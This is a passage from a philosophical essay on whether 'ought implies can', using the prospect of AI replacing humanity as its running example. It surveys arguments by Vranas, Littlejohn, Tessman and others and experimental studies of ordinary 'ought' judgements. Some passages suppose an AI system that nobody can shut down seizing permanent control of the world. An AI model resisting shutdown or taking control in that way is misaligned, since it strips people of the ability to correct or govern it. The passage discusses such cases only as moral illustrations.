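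They explain that their "ought" is meant for deliberation, so it permits only what people can still achieve. For judging the past, they suggest another "ought", based on what was best at some earlier moment, when better histories were still possible. They also define an ideal "ought", based only on the best histories of all. They can therefore say both that replacement ought to happen, given what is now settled, and that ideally it ought never to happen. Their principle does not support welcoming replacement on the grounds that it is inevitable.

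### Neither obligatory nor forbidden

In *Beyond Ought-Implies-Can*, Vranas (2024) argues that what is settled is neither obligatory nor forbidden. This adds to the version of "ought implies can" that Vranas defended in 2007, because it applies to whatever past events have already determined, even if no one's inability is the cause.

Suppose a woman takes out a loan on Friday and agrees to repay it in ten monthly instalments, the first due on Monday. She misses the first payment, so by Tuesday she can no longer pay all ten on time. Does she still have an obligation to pay all ten on time?

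Vranas argues that on Tuesday she has no obligation to pay the first instalment on time. If she did, she would be forbidden to do anything still possible that was incompatible with paying on time. Paying late is incompatible with it, because she can't pay the same instalment twice, so she would be forbidden to pay late. But she clearly isn't. In fact, she now has an obligation to pay as soon as she can.

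The bank may still be worse off than if she had paid on Monday. A new obligation has taken the place of the old one, just as the duty to secure caring successors takes the place of the duty to prevent replacement.

Vranas also gives a general argument. Let P be something obligatory now, and let H be the whole history of the world up to now. He claims that each of these statements follows from the one before:

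1. P is obligatory.
2. P is obligatory given H.
3. P and H together are obligatory given H.
4. P and H together are logically possible.

The move from 2 to 3 relies on the fact that taking H as given limits us to possibilities in which H is true. The move from 3 to 4 relies on the principle that nothing logically impossible is obligatory. If all the steps are sound, nothing that history has ruled out can be obligatory.

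The move from 1 to 2 is the least obvious, and Vranas supports it with an example. At five o'clock a commander orders a soldier to stand watch from midnight. At six she announces that nobody has to stand watch if the alert is lifted before midnight. At eight the alert is lifted. Until eight the soldier is obliged to stand watch, even though he is not obliged to do so given that the alert is lifted. From eight the lifting of the alert is part of history, so he is no longer obliged to stand watch.

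An argument of the same form shows that nothing history has ruled out can be forbidden, so what is settled isn't obligatory either. If the replacement of humanity by AI were obligatory, its not happening would be forbidden. But if the replacement is settled, history has ruled out its not happening, so its not happening isn't forbidden.

Vranas thinks that the opposite principle, that whatever is settled is obligatory, has absurd consequences. If you promise to call a friend by two o'clock and do so, it would remain obligatory forever that you call by two, even after you died. If one man killed another, it would from then on be obligatory that he kill him at some time. Vranas allows that Loewer and Belzer may not really disagree with him, because they may not mean "obligatory" when they say that something "ought to be".

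Therefore, if replacement is inevitable, nobody has a duty to prevent it or to bring it about. Shapiro reads Faggella as holding that humanity is morally required to create a superior species and step aside. Humanity can have that duty only if replacement is not inevitable.

It also doesn't follow that a settled replacement is permissible. Vranas concludes that what is settled is not forbidden, but adds that showing it to be permissible would take a further argument. The people who made the replacement inevitable may also have acted wrongly. On Vranas's view, Lincoln's assassination is no longer forbidden, because it is too late to forbid it, but it was forbidden before it happened.

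The claim that what is settled cannot be obligatory resembles the principle that "ought" implies "able not to". Elzein argues in *Determinism, "Ought" Implies "Can" and Moral Obligation* that there is little reason to accept that principle. If a guard has a duty to stay at his post all night and his door jams without his noticing, he cannot leave, but many people would say that he still has a duty to stay. Vranas could answer that his principle doesn't apply here, because history alone doesn't guarantee that the guard will stay. But even if the guard has a duty to do something he can't avoid, the duty comes from his job and not from the jammed door. Similarly, if people could have a duty to bring about an inevitable replacement, the reason for it would have to be something other than its inevitability.

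### Hastening or shaping what is settled

Even if AI is certain to replace humanity at some time, people might still be able to affect when that happens and what the successors are like. They could then have duties about both. For example, a company might be forbidden to bring the replacement forward by ten years, or required to keep testing whether its systems care about people.

This seems to raise a logical problem. Normally, when two things together are obligatory, each of them is. So if it is obligatory that caring successors replace humanity, it seems obligatory that successors replace humanity. This inference causes no trouble on Loewer and Belzer's principle, which already implies that a settled replacement ought to happen, but it would lead to a contradiction on Vranas's view.

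Vranas avoids the contradiction by denying that the inference always works. Suppose he is obliged to pay his taxes this year. He accepts that it is then obligatory that both he pay his taxes this year and Lincoln be assassinated at some time. He grants that this seems false, but attributes the appearance to three tempting arguments that he considers unsound. One is that Lincoln's assassination would then be obligatory by itself. Vranas replies that when part of what is obligatory is already settled, that part is not obligatory by itself.

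The reasoning is less strange in ordinary cases. A nurse who cannot save a dying patient may have a duty to make sure he dies without pain, but she has no duty to make sure he dies. Similarly, engineers who could not prevent replacement might have a duty to make the successors caring, and it would be unfair to tell them that by working on this they had agreed that humanity should be replaced.

Vranas also uses "settled" in a strict sense. He counts only truths that are not about any later time as part of the history of the world up to now. This excludes the laws of nature, which are about all times. So it is not settled today that the sun will rise tomorrow, even if history and the laws of nature together guarantee it. Nor is it settled that an asteroid nobody can deflect will hit the Earth, although the impact is unavoidable.

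He thinks we are never obliged to do what the laws of nature alone rule out, such as running faster than light. But he does not rely on the stronger claim that we are never obliged to do what history and the laws together rule out. On that claim, if history and the laws guaranteed that he would kill someone tomorrow, he would have no obligation not to. So a confident forecast that AI will replace humanity, even one based on perfect knowledge of physics and human psychology, would not show that replacement is settled in his sense. It might still show that nobody can prevent replacement, and then "ought implies can" would be enough to remove everyone's duty to prevent it.

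### Requirements that fall on nobody

The difference between what is unavoidable and what is settled complicates the matter. Vranas thinks something can be morally required without being required of anyone.

In one of his examples, an accountant is responsible for seeing that her company's tax return is filed by five o'clock. At 4:55 the computer network crashes, and nobody can file the return in time. By "ought implies can", she is no longer obligated to see that it is filed by five. But the tax regulation is still in force, so one might say it is still obligatory that the return be filed by five.

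Vranas argues more firmly from the example of a race. Two runners have each promised to win a gold medal, and each is able to win. Both would keep their promises if they tied for first place, but nobody can make them tie. Vranas holds that it is obligatory that both win, although no person or group can bring this about. On his view, such impersonal requirements lapse when history rules out their fulfilment, but not merely because no one is able to fulfil them.

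An unavoidable replacement may violate a moral requirement as well as being bad. Suppose all governments sign a morally binding treaty under which AI must never take control from humanity, and later lose the power to enforce it. Nobody would then have a duty to prevent the takeover. But until it was settled that the takeover would happen, it could still be morally required that it not happen.

One might reply that an "ought" that applies to nobody is only a claim about what would be better. The philosopher James Forrester takes this view of "There should be no more war", which he thinks means little more than that a world without war would be better. Vranas agrees that some "ought to be" statements are evaluative in this way, but he insists that others are deontic. If two strangers have each promised to vote, it ought to be that both vote. This is because they promised, and it would be true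 even if their votes made the world worse.

He draws the same distinction with two cases. In the first, an official asks two parents for bribes. In the second, the official asks them to donate the same sums to a charity they know is wasteful. In both cases it would be best if neither parent paid. But only the bribe violates an obligation, so only in the first case is it obligatory that neither pays.

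Under Vranas's distinction, replacement would not violate a requirement just because it was bad. The requirement would need some further basis, such as a promise, a binding law or perhaps a right. Many people who say that AI ought not to replace humanity probably have no such basis in mind and mean only that replacement would be much worse than the alternative. Vranas's argument about what is settled applies to obligations, so it gives them no reason to withdraw that claim, even if the replacement has already happened.

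## Whether inability cancels a duty: the arguments for and against

If "ought implies can" is false, people might still have a duty to prevent a replacement that nobody can prevent. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) report that many philosophers accept the principle, and that most of them think it follows from the concepts of "ought" and "can". They name Michael Stocker, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Peter Graham among the few who reject it.

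### Deliberation, blame and advice

The British moral philosopher R. M. Hare connected the principle with deliberation, since we ask what we ought to do when we are deciding what to do, and we can't decide to do what is out of our control. Alex King quotes Hare on this in *‘Ought Implies Can’*. Hare thinks the question of whether someone ought to do something arises only if that person can do it, just as the question of whether the King of France is wise arises only if France has a king.

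This may give people who cannot stop AI a good reason not to deliberate about stopping it, but it doesn't show that they have no duty to stop it. Mizrahi (2009), in *‘Ought’ Does Not Imply ‘Can’*, points out that Hare used "implies" to mean something weaker than logical entailment. If the question does not arise, then "humanity ought to stop AI" is perhaps neither true nor false, whereas the argument from inevitability works only if it is false.

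King doubts that even Hare's weaker relation holds. Someone who says "my cat isn't on the mat" takes it for granted that she has a cat, just as she would if she said that the cat was on the mat. If "ought" worked the same way, people who denied that Taylor ought to help his mother would be taking it for granted that he could. But suppose Avery says that Taylor should help his mother recover from surgery, and Zelda answers that he shouldn't, because he was in the same accident and can't get out of bed. Zelda's answer makes sense, and her reason for denying the duty is that Taylor can't help.

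A second argument starts from blame. A lifeguard who cannot reach a swimmer because she has just broken her leg doesn't deserve blame, and some philosophers infer that she had no duty to reach him. But perhaps she did have the duty and her broken leg excuses her failure to fulfill it. People usually make excuses for things they should not have done, so critics of the principle can treat the excuse as evidence that the duty remained. Vranas replies that inability is a justification, not an excuse, so the lifeguard did nothing wrong. He still doesn't think the usual arguments from blame and advice establish the principle.

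The argument from advice relies on how people respond when they learn that someone can't do something. Littlejohn, in *'Ought', 'Can', and Practical Reasons*, imagines that Smith finds Jones in a chair after a robbery and tells him he ought to call the police. Jones explains that he can't, because the robber tied him to the chair. Smith then says that Jones ought to ask someone to untie him. Smith seems to have discovered that his first statement was false.

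But Littlejohn adds a second conversation, in which Smith tells Jones to leave his drab living room as it is. Jones is unwilling, so Smith tells him to paint it yellow instead. Smith has changed his advice again, but nobody concludes from this that "ought" implies "is willing". Similarly, if the directors of an AI company refuse to halt development, their advisers may start recommending better safety tests, even though the directors may have had a duty to halt all along.

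### From duties to reasons, and from reasons to abilities

Vranas offers a different argument, with three premises:

1. If an agent has a duty to do something, the agent has a reason to do it.
2. If an agent has a reason to do something, doing it is a potential action of that agent.
3. If doing something is a potential action of an agent, the agent can do it.

It follows that an agent who has a duty to do something can do it. The third premise is true by definition, because Vranas uses "potential action" to mean something the agent has the ability and opportunity to do. For example, lifting a truck with his bare hands is conceivable but isn't a potential action of his. The first premise is fairly safe, since it requires only some reason, not a decisive one.

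The argument therefore depends mainly on the second premise, which Vranas says sounds almost like a tautology to him. Reasons for belief are reasons for potential beliefs, so reasons for action should be reasons for potential actions. He admits some readers may find this premise more controversial than "ought implies can" itself.

Vranas supports the claim that people have a reason to do something only if they can do it by showing what can follow from rejecting it. Suppose people have a reason to do whatever would be good for them, whether or not they can do it. Then a woman under attack from a nuclear missile has a reason to make it vanish by waving at it. Vranas thinks this is clearly false. It might be wonderful if she could stop the missile that way, but that gives her no reason to wave. On this view, people likewise have no reason to switch off an AI that nobody can switch off, even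 if doing so would be good for them.

Littlejohn thinks the second premise is false, and his main example is less fanciful. Someone asks Jones to give alms to the poor, but he has spent his last money on coffee and cigarettes. He could get more only by murdering a passer-by. Littlejohn thinks Jones has a reason to give alms, but that this is not a reason to murder anyone. So Jones has a reason to do something he can't do, namely help the poor without killing for the money.

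Littlejohn's evidence is that Jones could reasonably regret not helping. If Smith gave the poor everything they needed, Jones would have nothing to regret. Littlejohn infers that, in the original story, Jones still has a reason to help after he becomes unable to.

However, the hunger of the poor could explain the regret just as well. They go hungry in the original story but not if Smith feeds them. A sailor stranded on a desert island who hears about a famine on his radio might regret that he can't help, just because people are starving. Defenders of the second premise can also say that Jones is able to give alms, though only in a horrible way. They can then accept that he has a reason to give alms while denying that he has any reason to kill.

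Littlejohn also proposes a weaker link between reasons and abilities. Perhaps people have a reason to do something only if they could do it in some circumstances. This would still rule out a reason to travel back in time and stop the Black Death, but it would allow Jones his reason to give alms. It might also allow people to keep a reason to prevent their replacement by AI after they had lost the ability, because they could have prevented it earlier.

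Littlejohn takes "ought implies can" to concern what people ought to do all things considered, and he does not conclude that it is false. He allows that people may have reasons and lesser duties to do things they cannot do. But Vranas's version also covers lesser duties, so if the alms example works, it counts against Vranas's conclusion as well as his argument.

### The late paper and the rare book

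Vranas begins his 2007 article with a dialogue between a professor and a student who promised to hand in a paper by nine in the morning but went to the movies instead of writing it. At 8:57 the student says that he can no longer hand in a paper by nine, so he no longer has a duty to do so. The professor objects that people could then get rid of unwanted duties by making themselves unable to fulfil them.

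King recounts a similar case that Sinnott-Armstrong used in 1984. Adams has a duty to meet Brown at six, but at five he goes to a film at a cinema 65 minutes away. It seems strange to say that he has already lost that duty.

Vranas responds that everyone should agree that such duties eventually lapse. At 9:01 the student no longer has a duty to hand in a paper by nine. If unfulfilled duties never lapsed, Vranas would still have a duty to keep an appointment at 8:55 on 10 January 1984, for which he was five minutes late. The disagreement is therefore about the few minutes between the student losing the ability to finish on time and the deadline. In those minutes it is still logically possible that the student will start typing at superhuman speed. Vranas finds it implausible that such an exotic possibility is enough to preserve the duty.

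He also gives an example in which a duty seems to lapse before its deadline. You promised to return a friend's rare book by nine, but you lost it in a distant country. At 8:30 you can buy the only other copy, at a price you can easily afford. Your friend would be miserable without a copy by nine but wouldn't much mind which copy she got. You seem to have a duty to buy the second copy and give it to her. If you also had a duty to return the first, you would have to give her both, and you clearly don't. So by 8:30 a new duty has replaced your duty to return the first copy.

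A critic could answer that your duty all along was to make sure she had a copy, and that this duty never lapsed. Vranas thinks his examples shift the burden of proof to those who say that duties outlast abilities, but he doesn't claim that they settle every case.

Mizrahi calls this dispute a deadlock and tries to avoid it with the example of a medic who never had the ability. A commander orders the medic to treat a bleeding soldier, and the medic, paralysed by fear, answers that he knows he should but can't. On Vranas's definition of ability, fear of this kind doesn't make the medic unable. Mizrahi replies that the example would work just as well if enemy fire physically stopped the medic from moving. But the change does seem to make a difference, because Mizrahi supports his judgement by observing that others might blame and punish the medic, and they would be much less likely to do so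 if gunfire had pinned him to the ground.

### What remains when a duty lapses

Vranas also has to explain why it is natural to keep saying "you ought" to someone who can no longer comply. In another of his examples, a man who has promised to marry a woman in Boston at nine boards a plane to Seattle at 8:30. He calls her at 8:57, and she tells him that he ought to be in Boston by nine. Vranas takes her to be blaming him, or saying what would be fitting. If the man is sorry and asks what he should do, she might tell him to come back as soon as he can, but she would hardly tell him to come back by nine.

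Vranas says that the man is to blame for boarding the plane, because at 8:30 he still had a duty to be at the wedding, and so a duty not to do anything that would make him miss it. Blaming him for his absence is also natural, because people are often to blame for the bad consequences of their blameworthy acts. Even if the woman had called right after he boarded and cancelled the wedding, he would still be to blame for boarding.

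Stocker objected in 1971 that if "ought" implies "can", people can never get themselves into a position where they have to act wrongly. Vranas answers that the man on the plane is not in such a position. He is to blame whatever he does next, but for something he has already done.

Stocker also described a meeting chair whose microphone fails while she has a duty to keep order. She would naturally say that the failure is preventing her from doing her duty. Vranas thinks that, strictly speaking, she should say it is preventing her from doing what would otherwise be her duty. This change in wording makes no practical difference to the meeting, since she still has to stand by and restore order if the microphone starts working again.

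The professor's worry that people could escape their duties has several possible answers. Vranas points out that even critics must accept that people can sometimes get rid of a duty. A student who killed the professor, for example, would have no duty to hand in a paper, because there would be nobody to hand it to. Losing the duty matters only if it lets the student off lightly, and a student who went to the movies still deserves to fail the course.

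The Kant scholar Barbara Herman raised the same worry about a debtor who squanders his money the day before a loan is due. Kahn, in *Some Contemporary Issues about Ought Implies Can*, answers that the debtor already fails to fulfil his duty when he squanders the money, so he hasn't escaped it. Kahn also describes a reply from Markus Kohl, another Kant scholar, who thinks the old duty does lapse but the debtor immediately acquires new duties that are more demanding.

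Vranas (2018), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, accepts the principle's consequences even when they are unwelcome. In one example, Paul promised his young daughter that if she ever earned a doctorate, he would immediately buy her an apartment in Manhattan. She studied hard and has just earned one, but Paul has recently gambled away his fortune and nobody will lend him money. Vranas says that Paul now has no duty to buy the apartment, but that his daughter has every right to be furious about the gambling.

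### Whether "can" is only a hint

Sinnott-Armstrong had his own explanation of why people find the principle attractive. If you have run out of petrol and I tell you there is a garage around the corner, you will assume it is open, although I haven't said so. The philosopher Paul Grice called this a conversational implicature. On Sinnott-Armstrong's view, when I advise you to do something, I similarly suggest that you can do it, but this isn't part of what "ought" means. So I could tell Adams that he still ought to meet Brown, but that since he can't, he ought to call him instead.

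If this is right, telling people to stop AI might be useless when they can't, but they could still have a duty to stop it.

King objects that the remark to Adams does not cancel a suggestion made by advice, because the first "ought" in it is no longer advice. King also thinks the suggestion is not always present. Suppose that at 4:59 a friend tells Adams that he really ought to meet Brown. Adams could infer that she thinks he can still get there, or that she thinks he can't and wants him to take his duty seriously enough to call Brown and apologise.

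A further problem is that conversational suggestions don't work in reverse. Telling you about a garage suggests it is open, but telling you that a garage is closed doesn't suggest there is no garage. Yet people regularly reason from "she can't" to "it's not true that she ought to". A swimmer fifty miles from a drowning child has no duty to pull the child out, and this seems to be more than a point about what it would be helpful to say to her.

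King's most persuasive objection is that people also use the principle when they are not talking to anyone. Nicole, a teacher, thinks to herself that a silent student ought to speak up in class, and that he is rude to keep passing notes to his neighbour. Then she learns that he is mute and was using the notes to ask questions about the lesson. She is mortified that she thought he ought to speak. She never voiced the thought, so she can't have misled anyone, but she now believes it was false.

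King has argued against "ought implies can" elsewhere and isn't trying to rescue it, but the objections make it harder to explain the principle away as a rule of polite conversation. Stern observes that people who dispute the principle seldom reject it altogether. They usually say that the arguments support only a weak form of it, which is not enough for the conclusion the other side wants to draw. This is a reasonable worry about arguments from inevitability, because only a fairly strong form lets us infer from "nobody can prevent this" that nobody has a duty to prevent it.

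### Duties to refrain

Peter Graham argued in 2011 that inability removes duties to act but not duties to refrain. On his view, people have a duty to give to charity only if they have the money, but they ought not to kill even if they can't help it. He relies partly on judgements about when we may use force. Suppose a man with an irresistible compulsion is about to kill a stranger. It seems permissible to stop him by force, and a natural explanation is that killing the stranger would be wrong even though he can't control himself.

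A defender of the principle can reply that we may use force because the stranger needs protection. Vranas imagines a woman whose uncontrollable physical reaction to a certain perfume makes her set fires. He compares her during these fits to a malfunctioning robot, to which the concept of duty doesn't apply. We could restrain her for the same reason we would shut down the robot. Between fits, however, she has a reason to make sure she can't set fires during the next one.

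Graham's view affects only part of the question about replacement. Even on his view, people have no duty to prevent replacement if they cannot, because preventing it requires them to act. But not building the successors only requires them to refrain, so if engineers really became unable to stop building them, Graham could still say that they were acting wrongly. Vranas would say that they had acted wrongly earlier, if they could have avoided becoming unable to stop.

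### Demands that nobody can meet

Lisa Tessman rejects the principle more thoroughly. In his review of her 2015 book *Moral Failure*, Alfred Archer illustrates her view with William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A Nazi officer tells Sophie to choose which of her two children will live, and says that both will die if she refuses. Many philosophers would say she should save one. Tessman thinks this answer is inadequate, because Sophie is required to save both children even though she can't.

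Tessman distinguishes requirements we can negotiate away from those we cannot. If I promised to have lunch with you but then have to take a neighbour to hospital, my duty to meet you gives way. But a parent's duty not to send a child to her death remains binding even when something overrides it.

In *The Impossible Demands of Morality* (Blog of the APA, 2017), Tessman says people don't arrive at such judgements by reasoning. They have an immediate feeling of "I must", which can persist even when they know they can't. Archer compares such feelings to the terror tourists feel on a glass walkway over the Grand Canyon even though they believe it is safe.

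The comparison also suggests an objection. The tourists' terror doesn't show that they are in danger, so Tessman needs another reason to trust the feeling of "I must". She finds one in what it means to love someone. A mother who weighed her child's life against other goods, to check whether she had a duty to protect it, would already be thinking something unthinkable. Tessman concludes that people should sometimes trust the feeling instead of questioning it.

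The philosopher Nomy Arpaly objected that people tend to judge only themselves in this way. A woman may feel that she has failed morally because she couldn't do something impossible, but nobody around her will think so. Why should we trust her judgement over theirs? Tessman replies that we want others to find it unthinkable to harm us, not merely to judge it wrong. Only someone in the situation tends to respond like this, so we would lose something valuable if we trusted only the onlookers.

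This is a good reason to want people to have such feelings, but less clearly a reason to think the feelings are correct. Archer has a related concern that Tessman's method may give too little weight to other people's moral experiences. He gives the example of people who witness heroic acts and may see them as going beyond duty, even if the heroes do not.

Vranas can also accept part of Sophie's predicament. She is able to save either child, so he can say that she has a duty to save one and a separate duty to save the other, and that she will leave one duty unfulfilled whatever she does. He would deny only that she has a duty to save both. He does reject conflicts between duties that remain once all the reasons are combined, because combining reasons is like adding numbers, and a set of numbers has only one sum.

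A father who expects AI to take control might feel that he must keep his daughter's future in human hands, even though he knows he can't. On Tessman's view, he may really have this duty, and he will fail to meet it. She says that impossible requirements make moral life extremely difficult, but she doesn't mean that people should try harder to meet them.

### A humanity that built what it can no longer stop

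Suppose AI companies can prevent an AI takeover until 2030, when they release a system that nobody can shut down, and the system takes permanent control of the world in 2035. On Vranas's view, the companies' duty to prevent the takeover lapses when they release the system. Critics who think a duty can continue after people make themselves unable to fulfill it would say that this one lasts until 2035. The two sides disagree about the five years in between, when nobody can stop the takeover. Neither has to say that anyone still has a duty to prevent it in 2036, after it has happened.

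Vranas would blame the companies for releasing the system, since in 2030 they still had a duty not to do anything that would make the takeover unavoidable. His critics could also blame them for breaking the duty to prevent it in 2035. But the critics' examples involve people who caused their own inability, so they give no reason to blame a girl born in 2031. Bradley's account of the blaming "ought" would also imply that she is not to blame.

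People could also be to blame if they did not know it was already too late. In another of Vranas's examples, you decide not to rescue a drowning child because you don't like getting wet. Unknown to you, there are sharks in the water that would have made the rescue impossible. Vranas says you had no duty to rescue the child but are still to blame for your decision. Directors who refused to attempt a shutdown in 2031 because it would cost too much could be to blame in the same way, even if the attempt was bound to fail.

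Vranas thinks that people have a duty to apologise for the bad consequences of their blameworthy acts, so the companies would also have to apologise for the takeover to the people they had harmed. Someone who misses an appointment because he is unconscious in hospital has no such duty, though he can express regret and may have to explain what happened. Similarly, the girl born in 2031 could only say that she was sorry the takeover had happened. A critic of the principle would agree that the companies should apologise, but would say that they owe the apology for breaking a duty as well as for the consequences of releasing the system.

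New duties don't always make up for the old one. The borrower could replace the book by buying the only other copy, and a debtor can often pay late with interest. But if humanity permanently loses control, the companies might owe people an honest account of what they did, compensation, and the use of any influence the companies still have over how the successors treat people. None of this would give people back their control. If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to receive an apology or compensation.

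Vranas's account of blame and apology also requires that an unavoidable outcome can be bad. At 8:57 the bridegroom can no longer get to Boston by nine, but his absence is still a bad consequence of boarding the plane, which helps explain why it is natural to blame him for it. Vranas would lose this explanation if the absence stopped being bad once it became unavoidable. Using "ought implies can" to argue that the takeover wasn't bad would similarly make it harder to say what the companies should apologise for.

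### An "ought" from an "is"

There is also a more abstract objection to the principle. Philosophers usually attribute to David Hume the thesis that no moral conclusion follows from purely nonmoral premises, or that we can't derive an "ought" from an "is". "Ought implies can" seems to allow exactly such a derivation:

1. If people have a duty to prevent replacement, they can prevent it.
2. People cannot prevent replacement.
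3. So people have no duty to prevent replacement.

The second premise is a claim about technology and politics. The first may seem to be a moral claim, but if the concepts of "ought" and "can" alone make it true, many defenders of Hume's thesis would call it nonmoral, like the claim that all uncles are male. The conclusion is about duty, so if Hume's thesis is true, it seems that the principle that "ought" implies "can" must be false.

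Vranas notes that Hume's thesis, that no "ought" follows from an "is", is hard to state without making it false. If there are no police officers, then in standard logic any statement about all police officers is true. The claim that there are none therefore implies that every police officer has a duty to refuse bribes, and also that every police officer has a duty to accept them. Philosophers have tried to exclude such cases, for instance by limiting the thesis to conclusions about whether a specific person has a duty.

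Vranas's main reply also works against the improved versions. He replaces "they can prevent it" in the first line with "it is logically possible for them to prevent it", and changes the second line to match. The principle is now that nobody has a duty to do what is logically impossible, such as drawing a round square, and even most critics of "ought implies can" accept that. But the new argument also moves from a claim about what is impossible to a claim about duty, so if Hume's thesis rules out the original argument, it rules out this one too. Vranas thinks we should then give up the thesis.

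Someone who wants to keep both the thesis and the principle can try restating the thesis. Brown, in *Two Versions of Hume's Law*, considers a version on which we judge whether the premises are nonmoral by joining them into a single statement, and any statement that implies a moral claim is itself moral. The first two lines together imply that people have no duty. If that is a moral claim, the joined statement is moral too, so the argument doesn't start from purely nonmoral premises.

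Whichever reply is best, the argument concludes only that people have no duty. Concluding that the outcome is not bad, let alone good, requires a further premise. Vranas can defend the step from "cannot" to "no duty" by comparing it with the nearly undisputed principle that nobody has a duty to do the logically impossible. There is no similarly undisputed principle that what nobody can prevent is good, or even not bad.

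## What experiments show about the ordinary meaning of "ought"

Many defenders of "ought implies can" think that the concepts alone make it true. If so, Henne and colleagues argue, competent speakers who learn that a person can't do something should deny that the person ought to do it, just as anyone who knows what "bachelor" means will deny that Pat is a bachelor on learning that Pat is not male. Several teams of philosophers have tested this prediction by giving people short stories and asking what the characters ought to do.

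### A promise and a car accident

In *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (2015), Buckwalter and Turri gave 80 US residents a story about Walter, who has promised to pick up Brown at the airport. In one version, a serious car accident leaves Walter physically unable to go. In the other, he is psychologically unable to go because of clinical depression. Participants chose the best of four statements, each pairing "obligated" or "not obligated" with "able" or "not able".

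In the car accident version, 80% chose the statement that Walter is obligated to pick up Brown but is not physically able to do so, and everyone who read this version agreed that he was literally unable to do it. In the depression version, 88% chose the corresponding statement, but only 32% of that group thought Walter was literally unable to go, so most of their answers are compatible with "ought implies can".

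Other stories produced similar results. Of 41 people who read about a lifeguard able to reach only one of two drowning swimmers, 93% said she had a duty to rescue both but couldn't. In another story, a small girl is drowning in a pond and the only person nearby is Michael, whose legs have been paralysed since birth. 95% of participants said that he ought to save her but couldn't. When a new group chose between statements about his "duty", 85% chose the one saying he had a duty to save her but couldn't.

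In the story closest to an unavoidable replacement, no human could swim fast enough to save the girl. Again, 95% of participants said that Michael ought to save her but was unable to. However, participants who wanted to reject this "ought" had to say that Michael "ought not save the girl", which sounds like advice to let her drown. Buckwalter and Turri corrected this problem for the story about paralysis, but not for this one.

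Participants did not blame Walter for the accident. In the last of the eight experiments, 85% of those asked about obligation said he was obligated but unable, while 97% of those asked about blame said he was unable and not to blame. Buckwalter and Turri conclude that ordinary morality rejects "ought implies can" but may accept "blame implies can".

### How the answers change with fault

A second team suspected that blame matters more. In the main story used by Chituc, Henne and colleagues (2016), in *Blame, not ability, impacts moral "ought" judgments for impossible actions*, Adams promises to meet his friend Brown for lunch at noon, and the drive takes thirty minutes. The story has two endings:

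- Adams leaves home at 11:30, but his car unexpectedly breaks down fifteen minutes later, so he can't meet Brown at noon.
- Adams decides that he doesn't want to have lunch with Brown after all and stays at home until 11:45, so he can't meet Brown at noon.

Participants read both endings. For each, they rated on a scale from −50 to 50 how much they agreed that, as of 11:45, Adams still ought to meet Brown at noon. When the car broke down, 68% disagreed. When Adams stayed at home, 60% agreed, although he was just as unable to get there. One participant wrote that Adams "won't be ABLE to but he still OUGHT to".

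In a follow-up with blameless characters, people's "ought" ratings rose and fell with their ratings of blame but not of ability. In a third experiment, participants said that a person ought to do something he couldn't do only if he had a moral obligation to do it and was to blame for being unable to. Henne and colleagues think this explains why the principle appeals to philosophers. In their view, philosophers assume that nobody is to blame for failing to do what they can't do, and overlook people like Adams who make themselves unable.

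Both teams reject the principle, but their results conflict. Most of Buckwalter and Turri's participants said that Walter was obligated after his accident, while most of Chituc and colleagues' participants denied that Adams ought to meet Brown after his breakdown. One difference is that only the question about Adams specified a time.

### What "obligated, but not able" meant

Kurthy, Lawford-Smith and Sousa (2017), in *Does Ought Imply Can?*, argue that people chose "obligated, but not able" because it summarises Walter's story, in which he makes a promise and then has an accident. Someone could choose it without thinking that he is still obligated after the accident. To test this, they gave 123 people the story with three different wordings of the answers.

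| Wording of the answers | Obligated and unable | Not obligated and unable |
|---|---|---|
| Original: "obligated … but … not physically able" | 88% | 12% |
| Reversed: "not physically able … but … obligated" | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| "Obligated … even if" unable, or "not obligated … because" unable | 5% | 88% |

The order of the clauses should make no difference if people mean that Walter is obligated and unable at the same time. In a second study, the researchers asked people who had chosen the original answer whether they meant that Walter was still obligated after the accident. Of 31 people, 23 said no. One explained that Walter was obligated "until he became physically unable to do so".

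The researchers then asked more clearly whether Walter is still obligated to go "under these circumstances", even if he is unable to, or is not obligated because he is unable. This time, 126 of 127 participants said he was not obligated. It made no difference whether the question used "obligated", "duty" or "ought".

The researchers used a story about a playground safety worker who becomes completely paralysed before he can remove some broken glass to check whether the words "because" and "even if" had pushed people towards one answer. With the clauses containing those words, 88% said he was not obligated to remove the glass, and without them 84% did. The majorities were smaller when lives were at stake, at 79% for the lifeguard and 73% for a version of the drowning girl in which Michael's whole body is suddenly paralysed.

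Many of the people who disagreed with these majorities had not accepted the story as told. Some said the lifeguard should at least try to save both swimmers, which she could do. About half of the 11 people who thought Michael was obligated interpreted his paralysis as fear and wanted him to overcome it. But one wrote that Michael's inability to move doesn't change the girl's situation, so "the obligation to save her is still there", which contradicts "ought implies can".

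Kurthy and colleagues convincingly explain the answers about Walter. Their explanation works less well for the version in which Michael has been paralysed since birth, because he could not have saved the girl at any earlier time. They did not retest that version. They also did not test a case in which someone, like Adams, made himself unable to keep a promise, and they limit their conclusion to people who did not make themselves unable.

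A reanalysis of data from Chituc and colleagues' third experiment found that, among participants who denied that the character could keep his promise, those who denied it less firmly were more inclined to say that he ought to keep it (a correlation of 0.32). In the second experiment there was almost no such relationship (0.07), so the results of the two experiments are inconsistent.

### How long a responsibility lasts

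Turri thinks the dispute arises because "ought" has more than one use. In *How "Ought" Exceeds but Implies "Can"* (Turri, 2017), he argues that people can use it to describe a responsibility, which may remain when a person can't fulfil it, or to encourage someone to act, which is pointless if they can't.

He gave 120 people a story about Alex, who has promised to deliver a package by four o'clock. Alex's sister Julia tells him that he ought to deliver it by then. In one version she adds that he can only just make it, and in another that it is no longer possible. On a scale from 1 to 7, people agreed about equally in both versions that Julia was describing a moral obligation (4.9 and 5.1). When the delivery was impossible, they agreed much less that she was encouraging him (4.3, compared with 5.8).

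This supports Turri's view of how people use "ought", but it is weaker evidence that Alex still has the obligation. Participants may have agreed that Julia was describing an obligation because she was evidently trying to describe one, whether or not she was right.

In his second experiment, Turri asked about the responsibility directly. To deliver a document by four, Alex has to start driving by three. Participants drew bars on a timeline to show how long various statements remained true. On average, the bar for Alex's ability to deliver it on time ended at about 3:16, and the bar for whether there was a point in encouraging him ended at about 3:17. But the bar for his responsibility to deliver it on time lasted until about 4:09. Turri regards this as a conclusive answer to Kurthy and colleagues, because the bars show exactly which times people had in mind.

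The bars do show that people's answers about responsibility weren't just about the time before three. But an average of 4:09 means that some participants drew the responsibility as continuing after the four o'clock deadline. Even most critics of the principle would say that a duty to deliver something by four is over by then. Perhaps these participants understood "responsibility" as being answerable for the delivery, which Alex would still be after four, whether or not he still had a duty between three and four.

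### Asking people to explain themselves

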